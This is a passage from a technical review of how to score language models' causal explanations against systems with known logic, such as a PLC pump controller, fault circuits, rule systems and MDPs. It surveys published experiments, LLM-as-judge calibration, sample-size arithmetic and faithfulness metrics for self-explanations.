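Most engineers would probably answer "the trip at scan 3", yet that answer has a lower F1 than one that never mentions the trip. This suggests a problem with counting every cause equally.

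Recall also depends on which scan the question is about. If every input stays false until scan 10 and the question is why the pump is off then, pressing Start at any scan from 4 to 10 would have turned it on. The reference list then has eight causes, so the recall of "the trip at scan 3" falls from 1/3 to 1/8, although the explanation is as good as before. Grouping the missing Start presses into one cause, "nobody restarted it", removes this effect, because the trip alone then has a recall of 1/2 at either scan.

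However, an omission can matter to the reader. An operator who wants the pump running again needs to know that it won't restart by itself, and they can't infer that from the trip alone.

The fairest rule is to penalise omissions only if the question asked for a complete list. "Which single changes to the recorded inputs would have turned the pump on?" asks for all such changes, so recall is an appropriate score. For an open "why" question, the main score should be precision, with recall over grouped causes reported beside it because precision alone would favour explainers that say very little. False causes should lower the score for both kinds of question, since an engineer who reads that a full tank stopped the pump may waste time checking a level switch that had nothing to do with the stoppage.

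### Wrong values and invented variables

Wrong values and invented variables deserve their own counts. Love and colleagues checked whether a reason gave the variable's actual value and whether the variable existed. "The pump is off because High is true at scan 5" gives the wrong value for High. "The pump is off because of low suction pressure" refers to an invented variable, because the program has no input for suction pressure.

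Exact matching of names can exaggerate the second problem. One of Love and colleagues' models referred to "UserEngagementLevel" when the real variable was UserEngagement, which a human reader would have understood. Other names, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the robot's program or surroundings. A list of acceptable synonyms would separate misnamed variables from invented ones, as long as the experimenter writes it before marking begins.

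The count of correct values also needs a stated denominator. If an explainer rarely names the right variable but always gives the right value when it does, it scores 100% when the denominator includes only correctly named variables and close to zero when the denominator includes every reason.

### Scoring diagnoses

For questions about failed components, the reference answer is the complete set of minimal diagnoses. The natural score is an *exact match*, which gives 1 if the answer lists every minimal diagnosis and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. This is strict, but an engineer who receives only four of five diagnoses may never check the fifth.

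Software has to compare the diagnoses as sets of components. The circuit with three multipliers and two adders has the diagnoses {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. An explainer that answers "A1, M1, M2, A2 or M3" names the right components, but three of its five single-fault diagnoses (M2, A2 and M3) contradict the evidence. Exact matching of the sets scores this answer 0, while precision and recall over component names would both be perfect.

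Exact match gives a nearly correct answer the same score as a nonsensical one, so it helps to also report the share of proposed diagnoses that are consistent with the observations and the share of the minimal diagnoses that the answer includes.

### Predicting the controller from the explanation

*Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps a reader predict the explained system's behaviour on new inputs. Measuring it doesn't require splitting the explanation into claims. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) measures it automatically, with GPT-4 as the reader. GPT-4 receives ten questions with another model's answers and an explanation of each answer, then predicts that model's answer to a new question. It never receives an explanation of the new answer, since that might give the answer away. In a control condition, it receives the same questions and answers without explanations,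 so any improvement over the control must come from the explanations.

Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could benefit from a good explanation by replacing the language model it was predicting with a simple formula whose weights they knew. GPT-4's prediction error, measured as a divergence that is 0 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.54 without explanations to 0.30 with a vague description of the formula and 0.16 with its exact weights. When ten people made the same kind of predictions about a real language model, their results broadly agreed with GPT-4's. On some topics, however, explanations helped the people but not GPT-4, so tests that use an automated predictor may miss a real benefit.

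For the pump, the reader would receive the explanation and the recorded trace, both with neutral names, but not the program, and would predict the output after various changes to the inputs. The choice of changes matters. Suppose the reader takes each input named in the explanation to be a but-for cause and assumes that no other input matters. Given the answer about the tank and the trip, the reader would be right about 17 of the 20 single changes (85%) and wrong about High at scan 4 and both Start signals. An explanation that no input mattered would also score 17 out of 20.

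The problem shows up in a balanced set, such as the three changes that turn the pump on and three that do not, including High at scan 4. On this set, the answer about the tank and the trip leads to three correct predictions out of six, no better than guessing. The answer "The trip at scan 3" leads to four correct predictions, and the complete answer leads to all six.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, the evaluating model bases its five predictions on the claims in each explanation, so different explanations get different tests, and one with a few simple claims may get an easier test. The paper suggests also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of situations. This is easy with a controller as small as the pump.

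### When a language model does the marking

Scoring hundreds of explanations by hand is slow, so experimenters often use a language model as a judge. Its errors matter least if it only translates sentences into claims and software tests whether the claims are true. A person then only has to check the translations.

If the judge decides for itself whether an explanation is correct, the experimenter needs to know how often it is wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct explanations that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have marked. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula that links the true score to the raw one:

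```
raw  = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)
true = (raw + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose one explainer is right in 80% of cases and another in 60%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The raw scores are 78% and 66%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points. The second line of the formula recovers the true scores. Its denominator, *Youden's J*, is 0.6 here. If J is close to zero, the judge can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and small errors in the calibration produce large errors in the corrected score.

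The correction can also make a comparison less accurate if the judge treats two explainers differently. Suppose explainer A is right in 70% of cases and explainer B in 65%. The judge rejects 70% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, because B writes more fluently. The raw scores are 72% for A and 76% for B. Correcting both with the figures measured on A gives 70% and 77%, so the worse explainer's apparent lead grows from 4 points to 7.

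Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data on exam questions. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Each explainer therefore needs its own calibration set, at least until the experimenter has shown that the judge performs equally well on all of them.

Because the system's logic is known, software can do part of the work of testing the judge. It can take a correct explanation, change the scan number, the value or the variable, and ask the judge about both versions. The solver supplies the correct verdicts, so the results show which kinds of error the judge misses. These artificial explanations may be easier to mark than real answers, so people should still mark a sample of real ones. Preferably, two people would do this independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Even with 100 wrong answers in the sample,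 an estimated specificity of 0.7 is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

Using a second judge is a quick additional check. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* replaced its evaluator, Qwen3-32B, with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method still came first, but its score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The two judges agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean identical scores), so scores from different judges are not comparable.

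### Baselines

A score means little unless we know what an explainer could get without understanding the program. Random answers are the simplest baseline. In Gross and Spieker's tests, they averaged 0.51, because many questions had only two possible answers or several correct ones, while the smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, scored 0.43. For the pump at scan 5, naming one of the 20 input values at random is right 15% of the time, but choosing at random among the three inputs that were ever true finds the trip one time in three.

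A template filled in from the trace is a tougher baseline. For example, it could find the scan where the pump last changed and name the input that came on in that scan. At scan 5 this gives "the trip at scan 3", with a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. That scores higher than the answer about the tank and the trip, even though the template never uses the program.

The experimenter can make this template fail by swapping two signals, so that the tank is full at scan 3 and the trip comes at scan 4. The full tank now stops the pump, and the trip clears the latch while the pump is already off. At scan 5 the template gives the full tank as the cause, but the real causes are the trip at scan 4 and the missing restart at scan 5. A template that names the input that came on most recently would get the swapped case right and the original wrong. Scoring the two traces as a matched pair rules out both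 templates.

The exact solver is at the other end of the scale, scoring 1 by construction. Writing its answers out as ordinary sentences and marking them in the same way is a useful check on the marking. If they score less than 1, the marking is at fault.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose one explainer is right in 80% of cases and another in 70%. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The approximate number of cases is:

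```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

Different cases for each explainer:
  variance = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37
  n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 = about 290 each

The same cases for both:
  only the better one is right in 15%, only the worse one in 5%
  variance = 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19
  n = 7.84 × 0.19 / 0.01 = about 150
```

Giving both explainers the same cases roughly halves the number needed, because a hard case is often hard for both. If the gap is 5 points instead of 10 and the two still disagree in 20% of cases, the number rises to about 620. An unreliable judge also increases the number needed. With a J of 0.6, a 10-point gap is measured as 6 points, which by itself nearly triples the number of cases.

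Detecting a large difference takes far fewer cases. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* used only 41 scenarios, but checking claims against the explained system raised the score by 0.22 compared with asking the model to reflect on its draft (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). Gross and Spieker used up to 20 cases for each type of question in each environment. A score of 0.7 on 20 cases is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so their averages are more reliable than the score for any one question type in one environment.

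These calculations assume independent cases. Asking an explainer the same question three times shows how much its answers vary, but the three answers still count as one case. Questions about the same program are not independent either, because an explainer that misreads a latch will probably get every question about that latch wrong. An experimenter who asks 150 questions about five programs learns a lot about how the explainer handles those programs, but not much about how it would handle others. It is better to ask a few questions about each of many programs, and to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole programs instead of single questions.

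## What language models have scored so far

Only a few experiments have scored language models' answers against systems with known logic. Each experiment set a different task: explaining why a robot made a decision, carrying out a controller's rules by hand, answering factual questions about a simulated environment, or finding the broken parts of a circuit. The models in these four experiments are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of errors models make than of how often current models make them.

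### Naming the cause of a robot's decision

Love and colleagues came closest to testing causal explanations. Their robot runs a memory exercise in which it shows a simulated user a sequence of symbols, waits for the user to repeat it, and then decides whether to continue, show the sequence again or stop. The robot's behaviour tree has 33 nodes, and 26 variables describe the exercise and the user.

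The default user scores 0.8 out of 1 for attention, reactivity and memory, and 0 for frustration. The researchers created four other users by setting one of these values to an extreme, such as 0 for memory, and ran each 50 times. In 196 of the 200 runs, the robot at some point behaved differently than it did with the default user. The researchers then asked why the robot had acted as it did the first time its behavior differed.

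The causal search identified the changed variable in all 196 runs. Two language models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion), received the same information in a prompt. One version of the prompt asked for a single reason, and the other asked for several full explanations.

| Model | Prompt | Usable replies | Named the changed variable | Reasons that named a correct variable | Replies with an invented variable |
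|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | One reason | 190 | 6% | 4% | 188 |
| phi4 | Several explanations | 195 | 20% | 22% | 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One reason | 195 | 45% | 59% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several explanations | 179 | 53% | 53% | 31 |

The researchers changed only four variables, so an explainer that always named the user's attention as the cause would have been right in 50 of 196 runs, or 26%. phi4 scored below that with both prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly above it, so it probably got useful information from the tree and the trace.

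An explanation can be correct even if it doesn't name the changed variable. The search found an average of 9.7 correct explanations per question, and 18.6 for the user with no memory, so a model limited to one reason may give a correct one that leaves out the changed variable. About 14% of DeepSeek-R1's single-reason replies did this, since 59% gave a correct reason and 45% named the changed variable. This doesn't account for phi4's misses, because phi4 rarely named a correct variable at all.

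The percentages also overstate the advantage of asking for several explanations, because they leave out unusable replies. If those count as misses, DeepSeek-R1 named the changed variable in 45% of runs with the first prompt and 48% with the second. When it named a correct variable, it gave the right value 58% of the time with the first prompt and 21% with the second.

Love and colleagues conclude that their search is far better than a language model at this task, which is true of the two models they tried. They concede that one long prompt is probably not the best way to use a language model, but they expect the same problems when several model calls share the work, because they consider hallucination inevitable. With the single-reason prompt, however, 99% of phi4's replies contained an invented variable, compared with 4% of DeepSeek-R1's. An error that varies this much between two small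 models could become rare in a much stronger one, which gives some reason to doubt their prediction.

### Carrying out a controller's rules

Language models could score low on causal explanations simply because they can't follow the rules in the first place. Kanagawa (2026), in *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, tested this with a fuzzy controller from Kanagawa's own 1987 master's thesis. The fuzzy controller adjusts the settings of an industrial feedback controller, using five percentages that describe how quickly the plant settles after a disturbance.

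The program looks up each percentage in one table to get a row number, then uses a second table to get the degree to which that row belongs to labels such as B and VB. The label with the highest degree determines the correction. If two labels tie, the program calculates the result for both and averages the two. The program has four stages and stops as soon as one gives a confident answer.

Each model received the specification as a PDF, explained how it understood it, and then worked through a case without writing code, reporting each step. A model passed a case only if its path, intermediate values and final result all matched those of Kanagawa's implementation. The four cases followed different paths through the stages.

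| Model | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini Think | 3 of 4 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3 of 4 |
| ChatGPT Free | 3 of 4 |
| Copilot Smart | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini Flash | 0 of 4 |

Five of the six models passed the case that ends at the first stage, but only three passed each of the two cases that need three stages.

Kanagawa sorts the nine failures into seven kinds. Three of the failures were misread tables. For example, Copilot Smart put a value of 23.97% in the row for 25 to 30%. Gemini Flash made four different mistakes. It treated a label as active because its degree was above 0.7, although another label had a higher degree. It also overlooked a tie, misread a table, and took a value from row 19 of a table that has no such row.

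Other models found the right information but didn't apply it correctly. Copilot Think Deeper found the correct row, where two labels tied, but used only one of them and gave a correction of 18 instead of 15. Copilot Smart reached a valid answer at the second stage, where it should have stopped, but added a result from the fourth stage because the answer format "always asks for a ΔKi label". A fixed answer format can therefore prompt errors.

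ChatGPT's mistake matters most for explanations. In the tied case, it ignored both labels with a degree of 0.9 and used a label with a degree of 0. In a repeat trial, it first recorded that degree correctly as 0, then stated that it was 1.0 and used the label again. Its log looked like an orderly account of the calculation, but one step contradicted the data.

The study has only 24 runs, with one specification and one reported session per model. Kanagawa wrote the controller, designed the cases and marked the answers. Gemini Think's result comes from a second attempt, after an earlier session got stuck in a loop. Labels such as "ChatGPT Free" don't identify a model version, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Four cases are also too few to rank the models, since a model that gets 80% of such cases right would pass all four 41% of the time.

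Kanagawa nevertheless concludes that the failures are architectural. A language model generates text from probabilities, the paper argues, so it has no built-in guarantee of preserving a value it has looked up, and more test cases would not change that. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a language model, and it passed every case. Kanagawa suggests that Claude's designers may have put more weight on following instructions. If better training can remove the errors, they are not a limit of the architecture. The need to check a language model before relying on it in a safety-critical system follows from the missing guarantee, not from these 24 runs.

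### Facts that an explanation needs

An explanation of a decision often depends on facts about the situation, such as which action was safer. Gross and Spieker tested language models on such facts in seven Markov decision processes: Frozen Lake, the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, a water-measuring puzzle, a delivery task, stock trading, job scheduling and dam control. They used a model checker to compute the reference answers.

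They organise the questions along three dimensions. The *object* is either a state or the actions available in it. The *scope* is one state or a set of states. The *mode* is a judgement about one thing or a comparison of two. This gives ten kinds of question:

| Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is success from this state? | The highest probability any policy can achieve |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | Whether the goal becomes unreachable without it |
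| Which action is best? | Any action with the highest chance of success |
| Which action is worst? | Any action with the lowest chance of success |
| How do all the actions rank? | Their order by chance of success |
| Does this set contain a bottleneck? | Whether any state in it is one |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | Whether success is impossible from any state in it |
| Which of two states is more promising? | The one with the higher chance of success |
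| Which of two states is safer? | The one with the lower unavoidable risk |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | The one that every successful run passes through |

The researchers also tried to pick hard cases. Each kind of question has its own difficulty score. For "which action is best?" the score is 1 minus the share of actions that are best, so a state with one best action out of four scores 0.75. For "which state is more promising?" it is 1 minus the difference between the two chances of success, so close calls count as hard. These are the average results, where the figures for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on random cases come from averaging the published scores for the seven environments:

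| Explainer | Hard cases | Randomly chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Choosing hard cases made little difference to the two larger models' scores. Gross and Spieker report a statistically significant effect (p = 0.035), which they call modest, from 220 comparisons, each for one model, environment and kind of question. The hard cases produced a lower score in 75 comparisons, a higher score in 61 and the same score in 84. A quarter of the comparisons involve the random answers, which difficulty can't affect.

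Some scores are based on very few cases. In four of the seven environments, every score for "more promising" and "safer" is exactly 0 or 1, even for the random answers. Random guesses on 20 two-option questions would be all right or all wrong only about twice in a million attempts, so each of these scores probably comes from a single case. Each still counts as much as any other score in the averages. In the water puzzle, which has seven kinds of question, answering one such question correctly instead of incorrectly raises a model's average by 0.14.

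Under the stated marking rule, an estimated probability is correct only if it equals the model checker's result. Random answers would almost never meet that condition, yet they scored between 0.40 and 0.75 on these questions, depending on the environment and on how the cases were chosen. The software probably gave partial credit for close estimates.

Averaged over all models, scores were lowest for finding dead ends in a set of states (0.59), naming the worst action (0.60) and finding a bottleneck in a set (0.63), and highest for choosing the bottleneck from two states (0.72). These differences are small. Only two of the environments have bottlenecks, so the bottleneck questions may be easier because of those environments.

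A model can also score points on the dead-end questions without understanding them. Half of the sets contained a dead end, so giving the same answer every time would score 0.50. Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on the hard cases in all seven environments, and all three language models scored exactly 0.50 on those in job scheduling.

Gross and Spieker regard correct answers as necessary for faithful explanations, which is reasonable when an explanation depends on the facts in those answers. A model that can't recognise a dead end has no basis for saying that a robot turned left to avoid one. But some explanations don't depend on such facts. For example, a model can explain that the pump was off because of a trip without knowing which action would have been best.

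### Diagnosing circuits

Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested diagnosis on 23 arithmetic and logic circuits with up to 15 components. They built the circuits by hand and published the solutions only after the tested models came out, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

The work is split into three steps. First, a model finds sets of equations with one more equation than unknowns, so the measurements can be checked against them. In the circuit with three multipliers and two adders, M1, M2 and A1 form such a set, with three equations and only X and Y unknown. Second, the model uses the measurements to see which checks fail, and each failed check gives a conflict. The third step turns the conflicts into minimal diagnoses.

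The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, which could also write and run Python code. They repeated each case ten times, except with o1, which cost about $30 for one pass through the cases. The best model was o1 for finding conflicts and o3-mini for diagnoses. The average F1 for o3-mini was 0.917 on conflicts and 0.784 on diagnoses.

The averages hide large differences between cases. The conflict scores of o3-mini averaged 0.917, with a standard deviation of 0.249. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.28, which occurs only if every score is 0 or 1. The conflict scores were therefore mostly near 0 or 1. An engineer would usually receive a correct list but occasionally one that is badly wrong, and could not tell which from the average.

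The models often did particularly badly when the measurements agreed with a working circuit, so that the correct list of conflicts was empty. An invented conflict could lead somebody to replace a healthy part. Tests of diagnosis should therefore include systems with no fault, which are easy to leave out because there seems to be nothing to explain.

The models' diagnosis scores fell as the number of correct answers grew. Some circuits had more than 150 minimal diagnoses, so part of the difficulty was listing them all. The pump questions in a typical test would have far fewer answers. The drop may therefore exaggerate how badly the models would do on small systems.

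The figure of 0.784 also isn't a score for diagnosis as a whole, because the researchers gave the models correct inputs at every step, even if they had got the previous step wrong. By the third step, the models only had to find hitting sets for a list of conflicts, which didn't require understanding the circuit. A model that started from its own conflicts would carry over its earlier mistakes.

The worked example in the first step's prompt mistakenly swaps the labels of two adders, so two of the three sets it presents as correct don't meet the definition. This error may have lowered the scores for that step, though the other two steps used separate prompts. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues call the results surprisingly good for models not designed for such calculations, but conclude that the models can't yet replace diagnosis algorithms.

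### Comparing the four tests

The scores can't be put on one scale, because a perfect result would mean something different in each test:

| Test | What the model had to produce | What a perfect score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues | A cause of one decision | Whether it also gives false causes |
| Gross and Spieker | Facts about states and actions | Whether it can say why a policy acted |
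| Sztyber-Betley and colleagues | Conflicts, then diagnoses | Whether it can do all the steps in a row |
| Kanagawa | Every step of a calculation | Whether it can pick out the inputs that mattered |

The four tests scored only explanations given as a formal reason, a structured file or a log with set headings. They therefore provide little evidence about the ordinary prose explanations that people usually read.

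### Newer models explaining refused requests

A more recent experiment did grade prose explanations, and it used much stronger models. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, collected 20 models' explanations of why a rule system had refused a request. Four of the seven rule systems control access to documents, code or computing clusters. The other three are simplified versions of US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. All seven are small enough for software to check every possible request.

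In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal, so the case is overdetermined, like scan 4 of the pump trace. Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high, which is true. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify it.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Such an explanation has to cite at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. This is the hitting-set rule that links conflicts to diagnoses. In six of the seven rule systems, 95 to 100% of the refusals that had several reasons could not be validly explained by citing just one of them. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so citing any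 one of them was enough.

The main prompt included the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. The models produced these results on 210 refusals chosen because several reasons could apply:

| Models | Share of explanations that were recourse-valid |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 0.44 to 0.97 |
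| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.92 to 0.99 |

Depending on the model, 74 to 97% of explanations named at least one reason that had contributed to the refusal. When the weaker models erred, they usually left reasons out rather than inventing them, unlike phi4 on the behaviour tree.

Models scored much higher when they reasoned more before answering. With reasoning mode switched on for three open models and a fourth set to reason for longer, scores rose from between 0.40 and 0.77 to between 0.89 and 0.99. One of them was Qwen3-32B, about the same size as the DeepSeek-R1 version that Love and colleagues tested.

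The commercial models' average fell to 0.84 when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, and the lowest score was 0.76. Arunkumar V reran three of the models with more reasoning effort on these refusals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.76 to 0.93 and GPT-6 Luna from 0.76 to 0.88, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only reached 0.78.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of 14 open models by 0.14 to 0.61. The models had therefore omitted some reasons because the prompt asked for a short note, not because they failed to find them. But the small models' explanations became longer and less precise, citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3.

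Gemma-4-31B also wrote explanations from only the request and the decision, without seeing the rules. Its score fell from 0.97 to 0.58, and on public housing from 1.00 to 0.15. The drop is good evidence that the model used the rules when it had them. But 0.58 is a high score for an explainer with no access to the logic, so any claim about the other models' understanding should allow for how well a model can score using general knowledge.

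Recourse validity is an incomplete measure of faithfulness. An explanation that cites every fact the person could change will always pass, even if most of those facts are irrelevant. Passing also does not guarantee that the advice is usable. Arunkumar V had 13 of the models address the person directly, then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. The advice worked in 8 to 56% of cases, although 37 to 95% of the same models' explanations were recourse-valid.

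A language model, Qwen3-14B, read the explanations and listed the facts they cited, so its mistakes could affect every score. Arunkumar V checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on 95% of them. The rule systems also have no memory, which is a bigger limitation for questions about controllers. Each decision depends only on the current request, so the test includes nothing like tracing the stopped pump back to a trip two scans earlier.

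### Work on PLC programs

PLC programs have memory, but recent studies have mostly tested whether models can write them. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* uses 301 tasks and compares generated programs with reference programs after every scan. *PLCWorld* runs generated programs in a simulated plant.

*Trace2ST* comes closest to testing understanding. Claude had to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from summaries of their input/output traces, without seeing the original code. After each attempt, software ran the new program on the recorded inputs and returned examples of any mismatches, up to three times. Of the 47 programs, 43 reproduced the recorded outputs exactly. On new random inputs, the programs produced the right outputs in 94% of scans.

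Most of the remaining errors were in parts of the program that the recording had never exercised. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, agreement fell to 83%, and one pulse generator that had seemed perfect fell to 13%. For 31 imperfect programs, the researchers gave Claude one of these harder traces as well and tested the new versions on another. Agreement rose from 80% to 98% because Claude now had evidence that the original traces lacked.

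The study also checked whether Claude was remembering published programs, a precaution that tests of explanations need too. The researchers changed the behaviour of ten programs but kept their names. Claude's versions matched the altered programs in 98% of scans and the originals in 41%, so it had followed the traces. Replacing all the names with neutral ones lowered agreement on new random inputs from 100% to 97%.

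Claude evidently worked out timers and stored values from behaviour, which requires more than reading them in a listing. A current model could therefore probably follow the pump's latch. But recovering a program is a different task from explaining one of its outputs, so this result doesn't show that the model would mention the trip when someone asks why the pump is off. The test was also narrow, since 30 of the 47 programs share a similar structure and the researchers tried only one family of models.

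Two studies of related problems did ask models for causes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Antkiewicz and Czarnecki, 2026) examines failures in cloud software, where a fault can cause symptoms far from its origin. The study simplified the setting so that errors would come from the model's reasoning rather than from too much data, and still identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure. A language model labelled the reasoning failures, so the counts depend on its judgement.

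Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, asked models to explain 34 bugs in digital hardware designs. o3-mini found the cause of all 34, and other leading models usually found more than 80%. The marking was more generous than on the behaviour tree, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 45 to 53%, because a model passed if any one of five attempts was correct. Under that rule, an explainer with a 50% chance of being right on each independent attempt would pass 97% of cases.

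## Using known answers to check the faithfulness metrics

The experiments so far used known answers to grade explanations. Researchers can also use known answers to check faithfulness metrics, which they rely on when nobody can compute the true explanation. If a metric doesn't distinguish true explanations from false ones when the answer is known, we have little reason to trust it when the answer is unknown.

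### Inserting a word

Most of these metrics are for self-explanations. Atanasova and colleagues introduced the word-insertion test in 2023:

1. A model classifies a text and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter inserts a random adjective or adverb and gives the model the new text in a fresh conversation.
3. If the answer changes, the inserted word influenced it. The new explanation then counts as unfaithful unless it mentions the word.

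*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B read a description of a man sweeping the ground and judged whether it implied that he was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the description left the question open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building" elsewhere in the description, the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

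The usual score is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation, without showing which parts of the input mattered.

Another version of the score divides the number of unmentioned influential words by the total number of insertions, then subtracts the result from 1. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this version but warns that it saturates when answers rarely change. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, so Qwen would score 0.986 even if it never mentioned an inserted word.

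### Correlating influence with mention

A useful explanation mentions the factors that affected the model's output and omits the rest. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) based a metric on this idea, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). The test inserts words into the model's input and measures the correlation between how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

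Companies don't always provide their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version, Phi-CCT:

```
influence = 1 if the insertion changed the answer, otherwise 0
mention   = 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word, otherwise 0
Phi-CCT   = correlation between influence and mention over all insertions
```

Repeating the whole input no longer improves the score, because the explanation then mentions every word, whether or not it mattered. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected Phi-CCT can't be above 0 if its mentions of words are unrelated to their influence. They also tested 75 models with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original CCT, compared with 9% for the word-insertion score.

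Phi-CCT also has a weakness, because its value depends on how often the insertions matter. Suppose a model mentions 90% of influential insertions and 10% of the others. Its Phi-CCT is 0.8 if half the insertions are influential, but only 0.30 if 1.4% are. When influential insertions are rare, even a low rate of unnecessary mentions produces more false mentions than true ones, which gives short explanations an advantage.

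Siegel and colleagues offer a second metric, F-AUROC, to avoid this. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, then plot how often explanations of each length mention influential words against how often they mention other words. The area under the curve is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones, no matter how rare influential words are.

All these metrics check only whether the word appears. An explanation that mentions an influential word but denies that it mattered would still pass.

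### Corrupting the stated reasoning

Another family of metrics changes the reasoning a model wrote before its answer and measures how the answer's probability responds. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give an example of each of four such tests:

| Test | What the experimenter does to the reasoning | Example | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
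| Early Answering | Keeps only the first third | A sentence about an athlete's sport stops in the middle of a word | 0.96, 0.05 |
| Filler Tokens | Replaces every character with dots | A list of the animals in a question disappears | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Adding Mistakes | Changes a word so that the text is wrong | "a city in Japan" becomes "a city in desert" | 0.99, 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords it | A comparison of two dates gets new wording | 0.59, 0.36 |

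In the first three tests, a large drop counts as evidence of faithfulness because the model evidently used the reasoning. In the paraphrasing test, a drop counts against the explanation because paraphrasing should not change the meaning. In the example, however, the paraphrasing model also added an answer, "No", so the drop can't be attributed to rewording alone.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning and whether an explanation describes how the model decided. Corruption tests measure only the first. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, but could still describe the decision accurately.

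Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a metric called CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. CC-SHAP gives a graded score, while the other tests they compared give only a yes or no. For GPT-2, an early language model, those tests returned the same verdict on every sample because the tests' edits didn't affect the model.

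### Testing the metrics on edited models

Zaman and Srivastava checked such metrics with a method called *Causal Diagnosticity*. They changed the information stored in a model to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful.

For example, one copy of a model is told that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy is told that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer, and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is an unfaithful one. A metric passes if it scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one for the first copy.

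A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5. The test has four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** the model answers a yes-or-no question, as in the Rihanna example.
- **Analogy:** the model completes a comparison such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", either because both cities are capitals or because each is in the country named.
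- **Object counting:** the model counts, say, the fruits in a list. The edits change which items are fruits but not how many there are.
- **Multi-hop reasoning:** the model combines several facts, such as how many children two people have.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers put the new facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match them. To check whether the edits had worked, they tested whether the model found the faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. It did so in nearly all fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so they call the analogy results unreliable. These are the results for the other three tasks, with averages calculated from the six published scores for each metric:

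| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Early Answering | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
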